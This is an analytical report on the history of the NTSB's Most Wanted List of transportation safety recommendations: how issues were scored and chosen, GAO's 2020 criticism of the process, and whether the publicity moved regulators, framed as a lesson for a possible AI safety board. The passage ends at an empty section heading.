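# The NTSB Most Wanted List: how a safety board without regulatory power pressed for its unadopted recommendations

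## What the NTSB can do, and why it made a list

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) is the United States government agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the country and selected accidents on railroads, highways, waterways and pipelines. It determines the probable cause and issues safety recommendations, which are numbered, published requests that a named body take a specific step, though the recipient doesn't have to comply. From 1990 to the end of 2023, the NTSB promoted the unadopted recommendations it most wanted to see acted on as the Most Wanted List of Transportation Safety Improvements. Its 33 years of experience with the list are relevant to proposals for an AI safety board, an independent body that would investigate AI incidents and issue recommendations it could not enforce.

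### An agency that can only recommend

The NTSB opened on 1 April 1967, the same year as the US Department of Transportation (DOT), and at first relied on the department for money and administrative support. This was a weakness because investigators might find that poor oversight by the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a regulator within the same department, had helped cause a crash. Dwight Jon Zimmerman, in *The National Transportation Safety Board 50 Years of Advancing Safety* (2017), a commercial anniversary magazine, traces this concern to the 1930s, when a single federal bureau both promoted aviation and investigated its accidents. After a 1935 crash killed a US senator, Congress concluded that the bureau was reluctant to admit when its own rules might have contributed. The Independent Safety Board Act of 1974 addressed the same problem at the NTSB. According to the NTSB's *We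 Are All Safer* (2005), the act severed every organisational tie to DOT on 1 April 1975.

Five members run the agency, each nominated by the President and confirmed by the Senate for a five-year term. They must vote on every accident report, study and recommendation before it is released. The NTSB has a small staff, about 430 people in 2017, and supplements it with experts from the companies, unions and regulators involved in an accident. These experts, whom the NTSB calls parties, help gather the facts but take no part in the analysis. Federal law bars the use of the Board's reports in civil suits for damages over the accident.

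The members cannot write a rule, fine an airline or ground an aircraft. Those powers stayed with the FAA, the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) and the other DOT agencies, as well as the Coast Guard and the states. The NTSB also does not weigh costs against benefits before it recommends something. It told auditors that the body receiving a recommendation is in the best position to judge what the reduction in risk is worth. Marion Blakey chaired the NTSB in 2001 and 2002, then became head of the FAA, where she read letters that she had signed in her previous job. There she had to consider the cost of measures that she had earlier been free to urge on safety grounds alone. Asked why recipients do not always act, she named technical feasibility and cost. Much of the resistance to NTSB recommendations therefore comes from a difference in duties, and publicity alone would not remove it.

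### From accident to closed recommendation

The NTSB usually has a team of investigators on the way within hours of learning of a major accident. Its analysts later draft a report, and the five members vote on the report and its recommendations. The NTSB sends each recommendation to whoever can carry it out, such as a regulator, a state legislature, a manufacturer or a trade association. A DOT agency has 90 days to reply. The recommendation is then open, meaning that the NTSB awaits action and tracks what the recipient does.

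The process worked for fire protection in aircraft cargo holds. ValuJet Flight 592 crashed on 11 May 1996 after a fire in its cargo hold. The NTSB had been urging the FAA to require fire detection and suppression systems in the holds of many passenger aircraft, and in May 1997 it added those recommendations to the Most Wanted List. The FAA issued a final rule in March 1998, and two months later the NTSB removed the item from the list. NTSB (1998) credited the issue's "heightened exposure" together with intense media attention to the ValuJet investigation. The effects of the two are hard to separate, because a crash that had been in the news for months would have put pressure on the FAA even without the list.

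Closing a recommendation is separate from taking it off the list. The NTSB closes one when it judges that the recipient has done what it asked or has achieved the same purpose another way. *National Transportation Safety Board* (2020), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), describes the timetable in the NTSB's internal guidance. Recipients should generally finish within three to five years, or within six to ten if a regulator or state legislature has to act. The Board also closes a recommendation, as "Closed—Unacceptable Action", if it decides that the recipient could have finished in that time but did not.

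The NTSB failed to win a requirement for child restraints on aircraft. In 1979 it recommended restraints for children who would otherwise travel on an adult's lap, and in 1999 it added the recommendation to the list. According to News21's *"Most Wanted" List Serves as Bully Pulpit* (2010), from a reporting project staffed by journalism students, the NTSB's head of safety recommendations called the measure a "no-brainer". The FAA repeatedly made clear that it would not force airlines to provide the restraints, and in 2006 the NTSB dropped the recommendation. When it explained the "Strengthen Occupant Protection" heading on its 2017–2018 list, the NTSB again pointed out that children under two were not required to have their own seat or restraint.

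By 2018 the NTSB had issued about 15,000 recommendations to more than 2,400 recipients and had closed 82 percent of the recommendations. Closed recommendations include refused ones as well as adopted ones, so this is not an acceptance rate. GAO found that about 1,200 recommendations are open at any given time. From 2014 to 2018 the NTSB issued 938 new ones, or nearly 190 a year. The number open also depends on how much effort the staff put into reviewing them. A recommendation to the states and territories has 56 recipients, and the NTSB must check each one's response. In the year before its thirtieth anniversary as an independent agency, the NTSB reviewed 59 such recommendations and closed 50. Those 50 had more than 1,700 recipients, of which more than 1,200 had taken positive action. By March 2005 the number of open recommendations had fallen below 825, the first time since 1975 that it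 had been under 1,000.

### Why the NTSB made a list

Craig Collins, also writing in *The National Transportation Safety Board 50 Years of Advancing Safety*, says the NTSB created the list because it had come to see that the number and variety of its requests might dilute the most important ones. A regulator has little reason to treat one recommendation among a thousand as urgent, and a reporter has even less reason to write about it.

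On 23 February 1990, a month after the White House announced his nomination as the NTSB's chairman, James Kolstad presented the idea for the list at the National Press Club in Washington. *'Ten Most Wanted' List Would Highlight Unimplemented Safety Recommendations* (Rosenfeld and Schulz, 1990) reported his remarks in the trade weekly *Traffic World*. Kolstad had spent seven years as senior director of communications and public affairs at Frontier Airlines (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1990). The NTSB modelled the list on the FBI's "Most Wanted" list of fugitives, News21 reported. Kolstad's background, his audience and the borrowed title suggest that he meant to attract the press, though this is an inference. The NTSB's own later accounts give the purpose as raising awareness among industry, Congress and the public.

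Besides attracting outside attention, the NTSB needed to ration its own effort, since a few hundred employees could not campaign for a thousand recommendations at once. NTSB (1997) reported that Chairman Jim Hall told a public meeting in May 1997 that recommendations on the list got "more intensive follow up activity" with the agencies and companies concerned. *Making the Most Wanted List*, an NTSB web page from the list's last years, likewise explains that the agency had to choose where to direct its advocacy because more than 1,100 recommendations were open. This matters for judging the list, because extra telephone calls and meetings could speed up a recipient's response even if no newspaper mentioned the item.

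The agency came to rely heavily on the list. NTSB (2019) called it the "primary point of leverage" over recipients it could not compel.

### How the format changed

Kolstad had talked of ten items, but the list the NTSB adopted in September 1990 had 18 issue areas, the headings under which it grouped its recommendations. Six of the headings in the NTSB's *Original "Most Wanted" list of Transportation Safety Improvements* concerned aviation and four concerned highways. The rest covered boats, railroads and pipelines, plus two subjects common to all modes, fatigue and drug testing. Many headings were narrow. "Pipeline Excess Flow Valves" referred to a device that shuts off the gas when a service line breaks, and under another heading the NTSB sought structural fatigue tests on aircraft over two lifetimes of use. The NTSB's present archive includes mandatory seat-belt use on the 1990 list, but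 the agency's earlier log of changes dates that addition to July 1991.

Narrow items could be finished, and for some years the list shrank. By the end of May 1998 the NTSB had removed 13 of the original 18 items, and the list had ten issue areas. But the Los Angeles Times (2003) found that four of the 12 areas listed in May 2003 had been there since 1990. Peter Goelz, a former managing director of the NTSB, told the paper that the whole purpose should be to get issues "addressed and off the list".

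Some items left the list without being addressed. In 2004 the NTSB removed one because the Federal Railroad Administration (FRA) had refused to adopt it. The item was probably voice recorders in locomotive cabs, since rail audio recorders left the list that November, according to the NTSB's log. An item's removal is therefore weak evidence of success unless the reason is known.

Two changes in the early 2000s made the list more pointed. From 2003 the NTSB marked each item red if the recipient's response was unacceptable, yellow if it was acceptable but slow, and green if it was acceptable and on time. The agency also began to list its recommendations to the states separately from those to federal agencies. Blakey, as chair, had pressed for more attention to governors and legislatures, and the division was in place by March 2005. By 2010 the separate federal and state lists held 53 recommendations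 between them. NTSB's *Most Wanted List Archive* has 21 headings for that year.

The NTSB then rebuilt the list. ISHN, a trade magazine for workplace safety managers, reported the decision in March 2011 in *NTSB streamlines its Most Wanted List*, and in June all five board members presented the new version at a press conference in Washington. It had ten issues, and ten remained the limit. Chairman Deborah Hersman called the list "the most powerful tool we have to highlight our priorities", according to ISHN's *NTSB unveils its new Most Wanted List*. The larger change was that the list no longer contained specific recommendations, according to *Most Wanted List*, the NTSB web page that explained the new format. The items were now broad subjects, and the associated recommendations illustrated what would help.

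"Eliminate Distractions" replaced the 2010 item "Prohibit Cell Phone Use by Motorcoach Drivers", which one regulator could have settled with one rule. On the 2019–2020 list, the new heading covered 12 open recommendations, ranging from revised rules for train dispatchers to a ban on nonemergency use of portable devices by all drivers. Staff admitted to GAO that nobody expected to eliminate distraction within two years. The 2019–2020 list was shorter than the 2010 list, but its ten headings covered 268 recommendations, five times the 2010 total and more than a fifth of all the NTSB's open recommendations. It became harder to concentrate the agency's effort and to tell when a recipient had done enough for an item to come off.

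The NTSB also lengthened the list's cycle. In November 2016 it issued its first list on a declared two-year cycle, for 2017 and 2018, to give industry, regulators and advocates more time to act. On 6 April 2021 the Board approved the last list, for 2021 and 2022. It included safety management systems for all passenger-carrying aviation operations, collision-avoidance technology on all road vehicles, and better detection of pipeline leaks. In 2022 the Board extended this list by a year and approved a move to a three-year cycle. The Transportation Department has dated that move to December 2020, but the NTSB's page gives 2022, and the Board's approval of a two-year list in April 2021 fits the later date.

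### Why the NTSB ended it

No list followed, and on 14 December 2023 the agency announced that it would retire the programme at the end of the month. Chair Jennifer Homendy praised the list as an advocacy tool, "especially in the days before social media", but argued that without a formal list the agency could advocate more nimbly for its recommendations and for emerging safety issues (NTSB, 2023).

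Her case is partly persuasive. A list took nearly a year to prepare, and a subject that became urgent just after the vote might have had to wait for the next list. But a standing Board order already allowed the NTSB to add an emerging issue between cycles through a faster version of the usual review. Social media had also been around for well over a decade by 2023, and in 2019 the agency was still describing the list as its main leverage. The announcement named improvements made since 1990, among them automatic train-braking systems, safer aircraft fuel tanks and booster-seat laws, but gave no figures on whether listing had brought any of them sooner. Homendy did not claim that the list had stopped working.

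The NTSB still campaigns for its recommendations. Its *Advocacy* web page, which describes this work since the Most Wanted List was retired, mentions partnerships with industry and advocacy groups and includes a request for the public's help, but it no longer ranks the agency's priorities.

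## How issues were chosen for the list

From 1990 through 2010 the Board chose the list at its meetings. In March 2011 the five members voted unanimously to rewrite the internal Board order that governs how the NTSB selects items. The new order created the ten-issue format, merged the state and federal lists, and had the members choose the issues each year by written vote, ISHN reported. In 2012 the NTSB moved to electronic voting. Nicholas Worrell, the head of its advocacy division, said in State Aviation Journal's *Most Wanted List Subject of March NTSB Meeting* that this reduced the time and resources the list required. The agency then presented the finished list at a media briefing, so outsiders no longer saw the members debate it.

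An October 2018 law required the NTSB to publish its selection method and instructed GAO to examine it. NTSB (2019) described the method in general terms. In March 2020, GAO reconstructed how the 2019–2020 list was chosen, using internal papers and interviews with Board members and staff. The Board order in use since 2016 called for five to ten issues, chosen for the size of the risk, the potential safety benefit, timeliness and the probability that advocacy would bring change, and left the rest of the choice to the staff and members.

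### Proposals from the offices

The process began in the four offices that investigate accidents (aviation, highway, marine, and a combined office for railroads, pipelines and hazardous materials) and in the Office of Research and Engineering, which supplies technical support and conducts safety studies. The communications office met the staff of each one in person, where it had previously relied on email, and asked for three issues. It gave them six criteria to consider:

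- accident data
- trends across several accidents
- an open recommendation on the subject
- the potential for deaths and injuries if nothing changed
- support from outside organisations
- the likelihood of closing the recommendations within two years

Only the open recommendation was compulsory.

The offices used this freedom in different ways. The aviation office investigates more than 1,300 accidents and incidents a year and keeps a database that goes back to 1962, so its staff started with trends, such as rising deaths in commuter and on-demand flights despite a constant accident rate. The marine office investigated only about 50 accidents in 2019. The Coast Guard records about 5,000 a year, but its data are not public and the NTSB has to request specific queries. Marine staff therefore looked for causes that recurred in their own cases, such as fatigue and distraction. The highway office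 began with its most recent reports, partly because newer issues tend to attract more attention, and then consulted federal and insurance-industry data. Research and Engineering favoured subjects that affected several modes of transport.

The offices did not have comparable evidence for their proposals. The aviation office could support a claim of high risk with a near-complete record of accidents, while the marine office had only a small sample. After combining overlapping proposals, the offices agreed to send 15 issues forward.

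### The scoring formula

Directors, deputy directors and other senior staff then rated the 15 issues. They used four of the six criteria, because the communications office wanted this stage to cover only the ones that most needed internal expertise. For each issue they agreed on a score from 1 to 5 for each criterion, multiplied it by a weight and added the results:

Total = (4 × potential risk) + (2 × likelihood of success) + (2 × external support) + (1 × number of open recommendations)

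The directors gave potential risk the largest weight because the agency's goal is to reduce transportation deaths. Total scores could range from 9 to 45. Staff intended to send the Board every issue that scored 30 or more.

GAO published the scoring of one issue, crash-resistant fuel systems on helicopters, which are meant to prevent a fire after an otherwise survivable crash. The senior staff gave it 2 for potential risk, 2 for likelihood of success, 3 for external support and 4 for the number of open recommendations. The issue received 22 points and failed. GAO's table compares this result with two hypothetical issues to show what the formula favoured.

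| Criterion | Weight | Helicopter fuel systems: score and points | Highest risk, lowest scores elsewhere | Low risk, highest scores elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Potential risk | 4 | 2 (8 points) | 5 (20 points) | 2 (8 points) |
| Likelihood of success | 2 | 2 (4 points) | 1 (2 points) | 5 (10 points) |
| External support | 2 | 3 (6 points) | 1 (2 points) | 5 (10 points) |
| Number of open recommendations | 1 | 4 (4 points) | 1 (1 point) | 5 (5 points) |
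| Total | | 22 | 25 | 33 |
| Reaches 30? | | No | No | Yes |

An issue with the highest possible risk score would fail, with 25 points, if it got the lowest score on everything else, but one with a risk score of 2 could pass comfortably if outside groups supported it, success looked likely and the NTSB had many open recommendations on it. Likelihood of success and external support together could contribute 20 points, as many as potential risk, so the formula gave a campaign's prospects about as much weight as the danger it addressed.

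There is a good argument for this, since the list was meant to get recommendations adopted and a small agency gains little by campaigning where nobody will act. However, the formula included no estimate of what the NTSB's own campaign would add. An issue with strong support and good prospects might have succeeded without the list, which also complicates any later comparison of adoption rates. The last criterion is harder to defend, since the number of open recommendations depends partly on how many the NTSB had chosen to write.

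The totals also had limited precision. The group generally relied on the relevant office to explain how well an issue met the criteria, and this was probably often the office that had proposed it. The order of discussion also seems to have affected the scores. Staff later argued that "survival factors", a marine issue about locating people in distress, had scored too low because the group voted on it first.

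### Where judgement overrode the scores

Nine of the 15 issues reached 30 points:

- shoulder harnesses in private aircraft
- flight data monitoring for commuter and charter aircraft
- weather preparedness
- speeding
- positive train control, which automatically brakes a train to prevent certain accidents
- pedestrian safety
- collision-avoidance technology in road vehicles
- distractions
- impairing medical conditions and substances

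The communications office did not send all nine issues to the Board. It dropped distractions because the subject had been on the list for years and staff thought the agency had done enough advocacy on it. It dropped weather preparedness because Congress had already acted on several of the recommendations. It dropped pedestrian safety because the issue had no open recommendation, which was the only compulsory criterion. The issue had passed two earlier stages because staff expected the NTSB to publish a study on pedestrians in time, but the study was late.

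The office also restored survival factors, narrowed to personal locator beacons, and altered three other issues. The draft that went to the Board had eight issues. Staff gave them titles meant to attract media coverage and attached every related open recommendation they could find, including 22 on speeding. They also told the members that a shorter list would leave more resources for each issue and improve the chance of closing recommendations.

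The members did not take this advice. Each of the five wrote a memo proposing changes, and four suggested at least one new issue. Three objected to locator beacons, which they did not consider a "top safety improvement". Two wanted to remove speeding, partly because they doubted there was a national desire to address it. The chairman and two other members asked for ten issues, partly because they worried about how the public would see a shorter list. The chairman also argued to GAO that a longer list could create more opportunities for advocacy.

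Staff consulted the office directors and proposed a list of ten issues, which the Board approved. Four of the issues were not in the draft: distractions, fatigue, occupant protection and the safe shipment of hazardous materials. Helicopter fuel systems also returned, as part of occupant protection. A member had proposed them after the NTSB investigated a high-profile crash in which the fuel system contributed to a fire.

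An issue with 22 points reached the list, while pedestrian safety and weather preparedness, with at least 30 each, did not. The Board may still have chosen well, since the crash investigation was relevant evidence and the members may have been right that distraction still needed attention. But the cut-off of 30 mattered little once the staff and the Board started to amend the results, and the wish for a round number probably lengthened the list.

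### Why the list did not follow the death toll

About 39,000 people died in transportation accidents in the United States in 2018, about 95 percent of them on highways. NTSB officials told GAO that the list did not necessarily reflect the largest threats to life, because such a list would contain only highway issues. Members wanted to address the other modes because accidents there still affected the travelling public. They also expected a list covering several modes to reach a larger audience, and officials thought an issue common to more than one mode would attract more attention.

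The pool of recommendations from which staff chose issues also gave aviation, railroads and ships much more weight than a count of deaths would. Every issue needed an open recommendation, and recommendations come mostly from investigations. The NTSB must investigate every civil aviation accident but can choose which highway crashes to examine. From 2014 to 2018 it launched 992 aviation investigations and 77 highway investigations. Highways accounted for 6 percent of all launches and 21 percent of new recommendations, far below their share of deaths.

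The list also did not always cover the deadliest problem within a mode of transportation. Flying (2019) noted that the 2019–2020 list omitted loss of control in flight, which remained the leading cause of death in aviation. It was not among the nine issues that passed the scoring stage, so the Board did not remove it after scoring.

A recommendation that addresses a larger death toll would not necessarily save more lives. A small change to train operations might prevent more deaths per dollar than another campaign on drunk driving, or far fewer. Comparing them would require estimating the effect of each measure, which the NTSB did not do.

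### The refusal to do cost-benefit analysis

In a 2018 law, Congress required the NTSB to describe to what extent it considered the reduction in risk that each recommendation would bring over time, how feasible that reduction was, and any other means of achieving it. NTSB officials told GAO that estimating risk over a period would require a cost-benefit analysis, which the agency leaves to the recipients of its recommendations because it considers them better judges of value.

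This reply covers only part of what Congress asked. Regulators naturally weigh the value of safety against cost because they have to justify their rules. Estimating how many deaths a measure would prevent doesn't require cost figures, and the NTSB's investigators may know more than anyone else about the likely number. Patchy data in some offices would have made many of these estimates rough, but they would still have given senior staff something firmer than a score from 1 to 5.

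The history of positive train control offers a better argument for the NTSB. The Board first recommended the technology in 1970, when its officials knew that nobody could install it yet but believed it could be developed. The idea would probably have failed a cost-benefit test at that time. Officials said that they judge a recommendation by whether it could prevent a repeat of an accident, not by how easy it is to carry out. If the Board limited its requests to what a regulator would accept, it would also lose some of the independence that Congress gave it in 1974.

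A drawback of this policy is that the NTSB can have no answer when a recipient calculates the costs and benefits of a recommendation. The FRA estimated that a recommendation to put breathalysers on all trains would cost about $80 million to install and $20 million a year to maintain. After weighing the costs and benefits, it did not pursue a rule. The NTSB had no analysis of its own to counter the FRA's.

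Cost probably affected the list anyway. Recipients are more likely to resist an expensive measure and industry is less likely to support it, so it would tend to lose points for likelihood of success and external support. Staff could therefore take cost into account through the scoring without stating their estimate of it.

### "Ripe for action" or the hardest cases

The NTSB's stated rule was to list issues "ripe for action". When it introduced the new format in 2011, it said it would select issues according to the progress made and "whether the impetus exists for change". But Kitty Higgins, a former Board member, told News21 in 2010 that items reached the list because they were "in many ways the most challenging", and that agencies would already have acted on easy ones.

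Higgins was describing the older list of specific recommendations, so the rule may have changed in 2011. But both ideas still influenced the selection for 2019–2020. Highway staff told GAO that they looked for issues where listing could produce achievable, measurable results within two years. Marine staff instead proposed the issues on which they had found it hardest to influence recipients, because they thought the Board members' involvement would help most there. The railroad office proposed positive train control, a long-standing problem, because compliance had been difficult to enforce.

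The two accounts are compatible when an issue has been stuck for years and something has recently changed, such as a new deadline or a prominent accident. Positive train control fit both, since Congress had set deadlines and the railroads were behind. Otherwise, the Board had to choose between stubborn issues and those where action was likely. Listing changes that were about to happen anyway would make the adoption figures look good whether or not the list had any influence, while listing the most stubborn cases could produce a modest acceptance rate despite real success.

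The NTSB seems to have doubted that most of the 268 recommendations on its 2019–2020 list were ready to be implemented within the two years. It picked out a "Focused 46", 17 percent of the total, which it believed recipients could and should implement in that time. The other 222 were on the list because they belonged under one of its ten headings.

### GAO's criticism

GAO compared the Board order and related guidance with a general framework for systematic decision-making and found that the NTSB's process met all seven components of the design phase, including a defined problem, clear objectives and a rule for choosing.

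GAO's auditors could not tell from the documents why the offices had proposed the 15 issues or why the communications office had sent those eight to the Board, and learned the reasons only by interviewing the people who had made the decisions. The notes from the meetings with the offices gave little insight into how the issues met the criteria or why they were better candidates than others. NTSB officials replied that their guidance did not require such records, but accepted that records could help an outsider follow the process.

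The public knew even less. The NTSB explained why each of the ten issues was dangerous and what it recommended, but not why it considered them ripe for action or why it expected progress on them but not on others in the next two years. The report that Congress had required did not explain this either. Officials said they had already written it when the law passed in October 2018 and had too little time to show clearly how the process matched what Congress had asked for. They did not plan to publish another.

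GAO recommended that the NTSB fully document its evaluations and publish its reasons for selecting each issue. It argued that poor records could cast doubt on the merit of the chosen issues and so weaken other organisations' efforts to address them. This is plausible, but GAO did not show that it had happened. The recipients of NTSB recommendations whom GAO interviewed complained mainly about cost and feasibility, which better records of the selection would not have changed. The stronger argument for recording the scores and reasons is that the NTSB could then have checked, two years later, whether the issues it had rated as likely to succeed did so.

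The NTSB accepted both recommendations. In a letter of 3 March 2020, quoted in Transport Topics' *GAO's Recommendations on NTSB's 'Most Wanted List' Prompt Action*, Chairman Robert Sumwalt agreed that the list's credibility was "vital" and that the selection process should be transparent.

### What changed for 2021

For the 2021–2022 list the NTSB replaced its six criteria with four. Staff had to show that an open recommendation and other findings or data supported the item, that recipients had not done enough, that the risk and the consequences were serious, and that focused advocacy by the NTSB could bring a benefit. As evidence that recipients had not done enough, staff could count unsatisfactory replies and the time since the NTSB first raised the problem, which favoured the hard cases Higgins had described. The advocacy criterion covered urgency, such as an approaching deadline, and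 also the potential for the NTSB's "unique voice" and a place on the list to push a recommendation forward. The 2019 formula had no equivalent to this.

The agency also stopped comparing issues across modes. Each office director ranked that office's items against one another with a qualitative tool, and the Board settled the balance between modes. This avoided the false precision of scoring a pipeline leak and a drunk driver on one scale, but the staff's ranking never compared the benefit of the fifth highway issue with that of the first marine one. Five of the ten items on the final list concerned roads, including the protection of pedestrians, cyclists and other vulnerable road users, which staff had dropped two years earlier for lack of a recommendation. The agency had never singled out that subject before, according to Streetsblog USA's *Protecting Non-Motorists Makes NTSB 'Most Wanted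 List' For the First Time* (2021).

The most visible change was the return of the public meeting. On 6 April 2021 the members questioned staff for more than four hours in a webcast session and then adopted the list unanimously, according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Adopts New Most Wanted List of Safety Concerns*. Sumwalt said that data had driven the choice, that the issues were ripe for action, and that the meeting was unscripted. All five members also discussed the list in a non-public session, according to a summary the NTSB released.

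The limit of ten items still forced the Board to make trade-offs. The draft had separate items on fire detection aboard passenger vessels and the safety of fishing vessels. One member pointed out that commercial fishing was the most dangerous occupation in the country. The Waterways Journal's *NTSB Unveils 'Most Wanted' List Of Safety Improvements* reported that the Board combined the two items into one to make room for rail worker safety. The members also stressed that the recommendations they had left out were no less important, although the list was meant to identify what mattered most.

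In April 2022 the NTSB revised the Board order again. The staff who manage the list now had to give the members a written justification for every proposed issue, together with the scoring worksheets, but they did not have to publish the worksheets. GAO counted the new requirement as carrying out its first recommendation. It accepted the recording of the 2021 meeting and a web page on the method as carrying out the second. The NTSB never chose a list under these rules because the 2021 list was its last.

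## How the list was publicised, and who used it

The NTSB aimed the list's headings at reporters and the public, who could understand "Eliminate Distractions" without reading the 12 recommendations under it. The recommendations themselves were for the bodies that could carry them out. NTSB officials told GAO that their agency had picked the name "Most Wanted" partly to attract media attention.

### The 2003 review

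In May 2003 the Board met to update the list, with its new chairman, Ellen Engleman, taking part for the first time. The members ordered a 30-day review of the agency's advocacy programmes instead, and suspended work on the list until the review was finished. The NTSB reported Engleman's reason, which was that "issuing safety recommendations, alone, is not sufficient" to meet the agency's obligations. She wanted a single plan that joined investigations, recommendations and advocacy.

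The Board acted on the review in August. It told staff to time meetings on the list to coincide better with the sessions of Congress and the state legislatures, to track how promptly recipients replied, and to form an advocacy team for the list's issue areas, with detailed plans of work and events (NTSB, 2003). The change in timing suggests that the Board already saw legislators as an important audience, since a regulator can act on a recommendation at any time of year.

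The NTSB also set up joint teams with federal agencies, called SWAT teams ("Safety With A Team"), to work through every open recommendation. In August 2003 it said the aim was to "clean up the record". By November 2003 the teams had discussed 94 recommendations, and the Board had closed 111 since the start of April, which it credited to the new focus. The 111 figure covers all open recommendations, whether or not they were on the list, and the NTSB also closes recommendations that it has given up on. The teams worked through meetings with agencies, so their results are not evidence that publicity was effective.

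### A campaign for each issue

By the time of the 2019–2020 list, the communications office wrote an overall plan for the list and then an advocacy plan for each issue, with the main messages and tactics. Staff in its Safety Advocacy Division chose the audiences. According to NTSB's *Advocating for the MWL*, a web page about the 2021–2022 list, staff held roundtables with industry and safety advocates. They drafted testimony for the agency's leaders to give to Congress or to state and local governments when an issue needed a law, and relied more on social media and public events when the aim was to change the public's behaviour. Internal guidance also called for public progress meetings, at which the NTSB discussed the list's successes and difficulties with outside groups and gathered ideas for future lists.

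Board members led the advocacy for the listed issues. One member told GAO that each of them generally took two of the ten issues, which could involve giving media interviews and speeches. Officials from three of the NTSB's five investigative and research offices said the members' support was a key benefit of getting an issue on the list. Listing determined which issues would get the members' time.

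The NTSB launched the 2019–2020 list on 4 February 2019 at the National Press Club, where Kolstad had presented the original idea 29 years earlier. A partial government shutdown had delayed the launch, according to Mass Transit's *NTSB releases its 2019-2020 Most Wanted List* (2019). The magazine, which covers public transport, also reported that the new list no longer included the previous list's call for better transit safety oversight. The NTSB streamed the event online and released a video about the list. Chairman Robert Sumwalt told the audience that Board members could speak and testify, but "we have no power of our own to act". He said the NTSB was counting on industry, advocates and government (NTSB, 2019).

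### The "Focused 46"

Sumwalt used the launch to promote the "Focused 46", a subset of recommendations that the NTSB thought achievable within two years. Officials told GAO that they had created it to highlight the list's most actionable recommendations. The subset restored to the campaign some of the precision that the list had lost in 2011.

The choice of the 46 is harder to understand. Twenty of them (43 percent) sought regulatory action, compared with about a third of all the recommendations on the list, although federal rules are among the slowest ways to carry out a recommendation. NTSB guidance allows six to ten years for such rules. Some of the 20 may have been close to completion, which would explain their inclusion. The 46 also included a blood alcohol limit of 0.05 percent or lower for drivers, which depended on state legislatures. NTSB officials said they would not expect all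 50 states to adopt the same recommendation within two years, and would count adoption by a single state as a success, although the recommendation would stay open.

The NTSB defined success broadly for the rest of the list too. Officials told GAO that success ranged from greater public awareness of an issue to any step towards carrying out a recommendation. Under the Board order, the communications office was to identify intended outcomes, such as measurable changes in awareness, so a campaign could succeed even if no recipient acted.

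### What 20 organisations told GAO

For its 2020 report, GAO interviewed 20 organisations about how they used the list. Ten had each received at least two of the recommendations on it: five DOT agencies, three state government bodies and two industry groups. The other ten were advocacy groups and industry associations that had worked with the NTSB before, including Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the National Safety Council. The sample was not random or representative, and GAO warned against generalising from it.

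Twelve of the 20 recipients said the list helped them keep up with safety issues or information. Fourteen said they could use its recommendations as evidence, for example to promote a programme, start a rulemaking or support their lobbying. None said the list had influenced their actions or made them more inclined to adopt the NTSB's recommendations.

These answers are compatible. Only ten of the organisations were not recipients, so at least four of the 14 that could use the recommendations as evidence were recipients. All five DOT agencies said that an NTSB recommendation could strengthen the case for a rule when data and analysis already supported one. Whether the recommendation was on the list didn't affect what they decided.

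Advocacy groups had the most uses for the list. Four of the advocacy groups and industry associations said that issues on the list generally received more media and public attention after it was published, which they could use to promote their own work. Four advocacy groups valued the expertise behind the list. One of them could not afford its own investigations and used the list to find or validate solutions. Another disagreed with the NTSB's focus on lower alcohol limits but liked its other recommendations on impaired driving. It also said that the specific solutions the NTSB concentrated on were generally easier to get adopted because of the attention the agency could generate.

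The advocacy groups and associations had all worked with the NTSB, so they were probably more favourable to the list than others would have been. A regulator is supposed to decide on the evidence and would find it awkward to admit that a publicity campaign had influenced it. The real difference between the two groups may therefore be smaller than it appeared in the interviews.

### Why recipients were unmoved

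The FRA had already said much the same in 2010, when it told News21 by email that the list played no part in how it answered a recommendation. It said that it treated all NTSB recommendations the same and had its own programme for identifying important railroad safety issues. The federal and state lists then held only a fifth as many recommendations as the 2019–2020 list, so the list's growth cannot be the main reason the FRA ignored it.

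Recipients had already heard from the NTSB about the recommendations on the list, because its staff correspond with each recipient until the NTSB closes the recommendation. One recipient told GAO that seeing a recommendation on the list did not make it more urgent. A regulator that has studied a request and explained its refusal in writing learns nothing new when the NTSB repeats the request at a press conference.

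Eight of the ten recipients also told GAO that the recommendations themselves could be a key limit on the list's usefulness. Recipients complained that the NTSB did not take account of cost, technical feasibility or political sensitivities. For example, the FRA declined to require breathalysers on trains, which it estimated would have cost roughly $280 million over ten years.

Officials at the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucks and buses, said that the NTSB's wording could be too prescriptive and often required a new rule, and that making one is politically sensitive. In 2011 the NTSB asked the FMCSA to ban both handheld and hands-free phones in commercial vehicles, except in emergencies. The FMCSA and the agency that regulates hazardous materials then jointly banned handheld phones for interstate truck and bus drivers. The FMCSA wrote to the NTSB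 that it did not have enough research or crash data to justify banning all hands-free phones as well. The NTSB closed the recommendation as "unacceptable action", which counts as a failure in its records even though the FMCSA had done a substantial part of what the NTSB had asked. Because the FMCSA's objection was a lack of evidence, a study of hands-free phones would have answered it better than a publicity campaign.

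NTSB officials told GAO that they knew about these difficulties but did not judge recommendations by how easy they were to implement. They said technology and politics keep changing, so a measure that is impractical today may become possible later. That is a good reason to make an ambitious recommendation and keep it open, but a weaker one for spending two years promoting a recommendation that the recipient has already costed and refused, unless somebody else can change the recipient's position.

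### Whether publicity works through third parties

Advocacy groups, legislators and voters can put pressure on the recipient of a recommendation or pass a law that requires the change. Sumwalt's speech at the 2019 launch relied on this idea, and there is some evidence for it. An advocacy group that had campaigned for mandatory ignition locks, which stop a driver who has been drinking from starting the engine, told GAO that it had cited the device's place on the list to show a state legislature that it was important. Elaine Weinstein, a former head of the NTSB's safety advocacy division, told News21 that it took a long time to convince parents to put children in the back seat, and that the Board could not persuade states to change their laws until public views changed.

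The NTSB's list of achievements is consistent with this account. It includes laws on drunk boating, booster seats, seat belts and the immediate suspension of drunk drivers' licences, most of which state legislatures would have had to pass. But the NTSB also mentions federal rules on aircraft fuel tanks, pilot fatigue and rail tank cars, and it shares the credit with industry, other government agencies and advocacy groups. The list of achievements does not separate the effect of publicity from the work of these allies.

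The ignition-lock example has the same weakness. The group was already campaigning for the devices when it cited the list, and GAO did not report whether the legislature acted. Well-organised national groups also campaign against drunk driving. A narrow technical change to locomotives or fishing vessels is much less likely to have outside supporters who could use the publicity.

None of the ten recipients told GAO that the list had influenced them. If listing had worked directly, through extra calls from staff and visits from Board members, at least some of them should have noticed more urgency once their recommendations were listed. The list therefore more likely worked through third parties, although recipients had reasons to play down any pressure. The evidence for this is strongest for state laws, where advocacy groups used the list to lobby legislators. A stronger test would compare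 listed recommendations that had an active outside lobby with similar ones that had none.

### Publicity since the list ended

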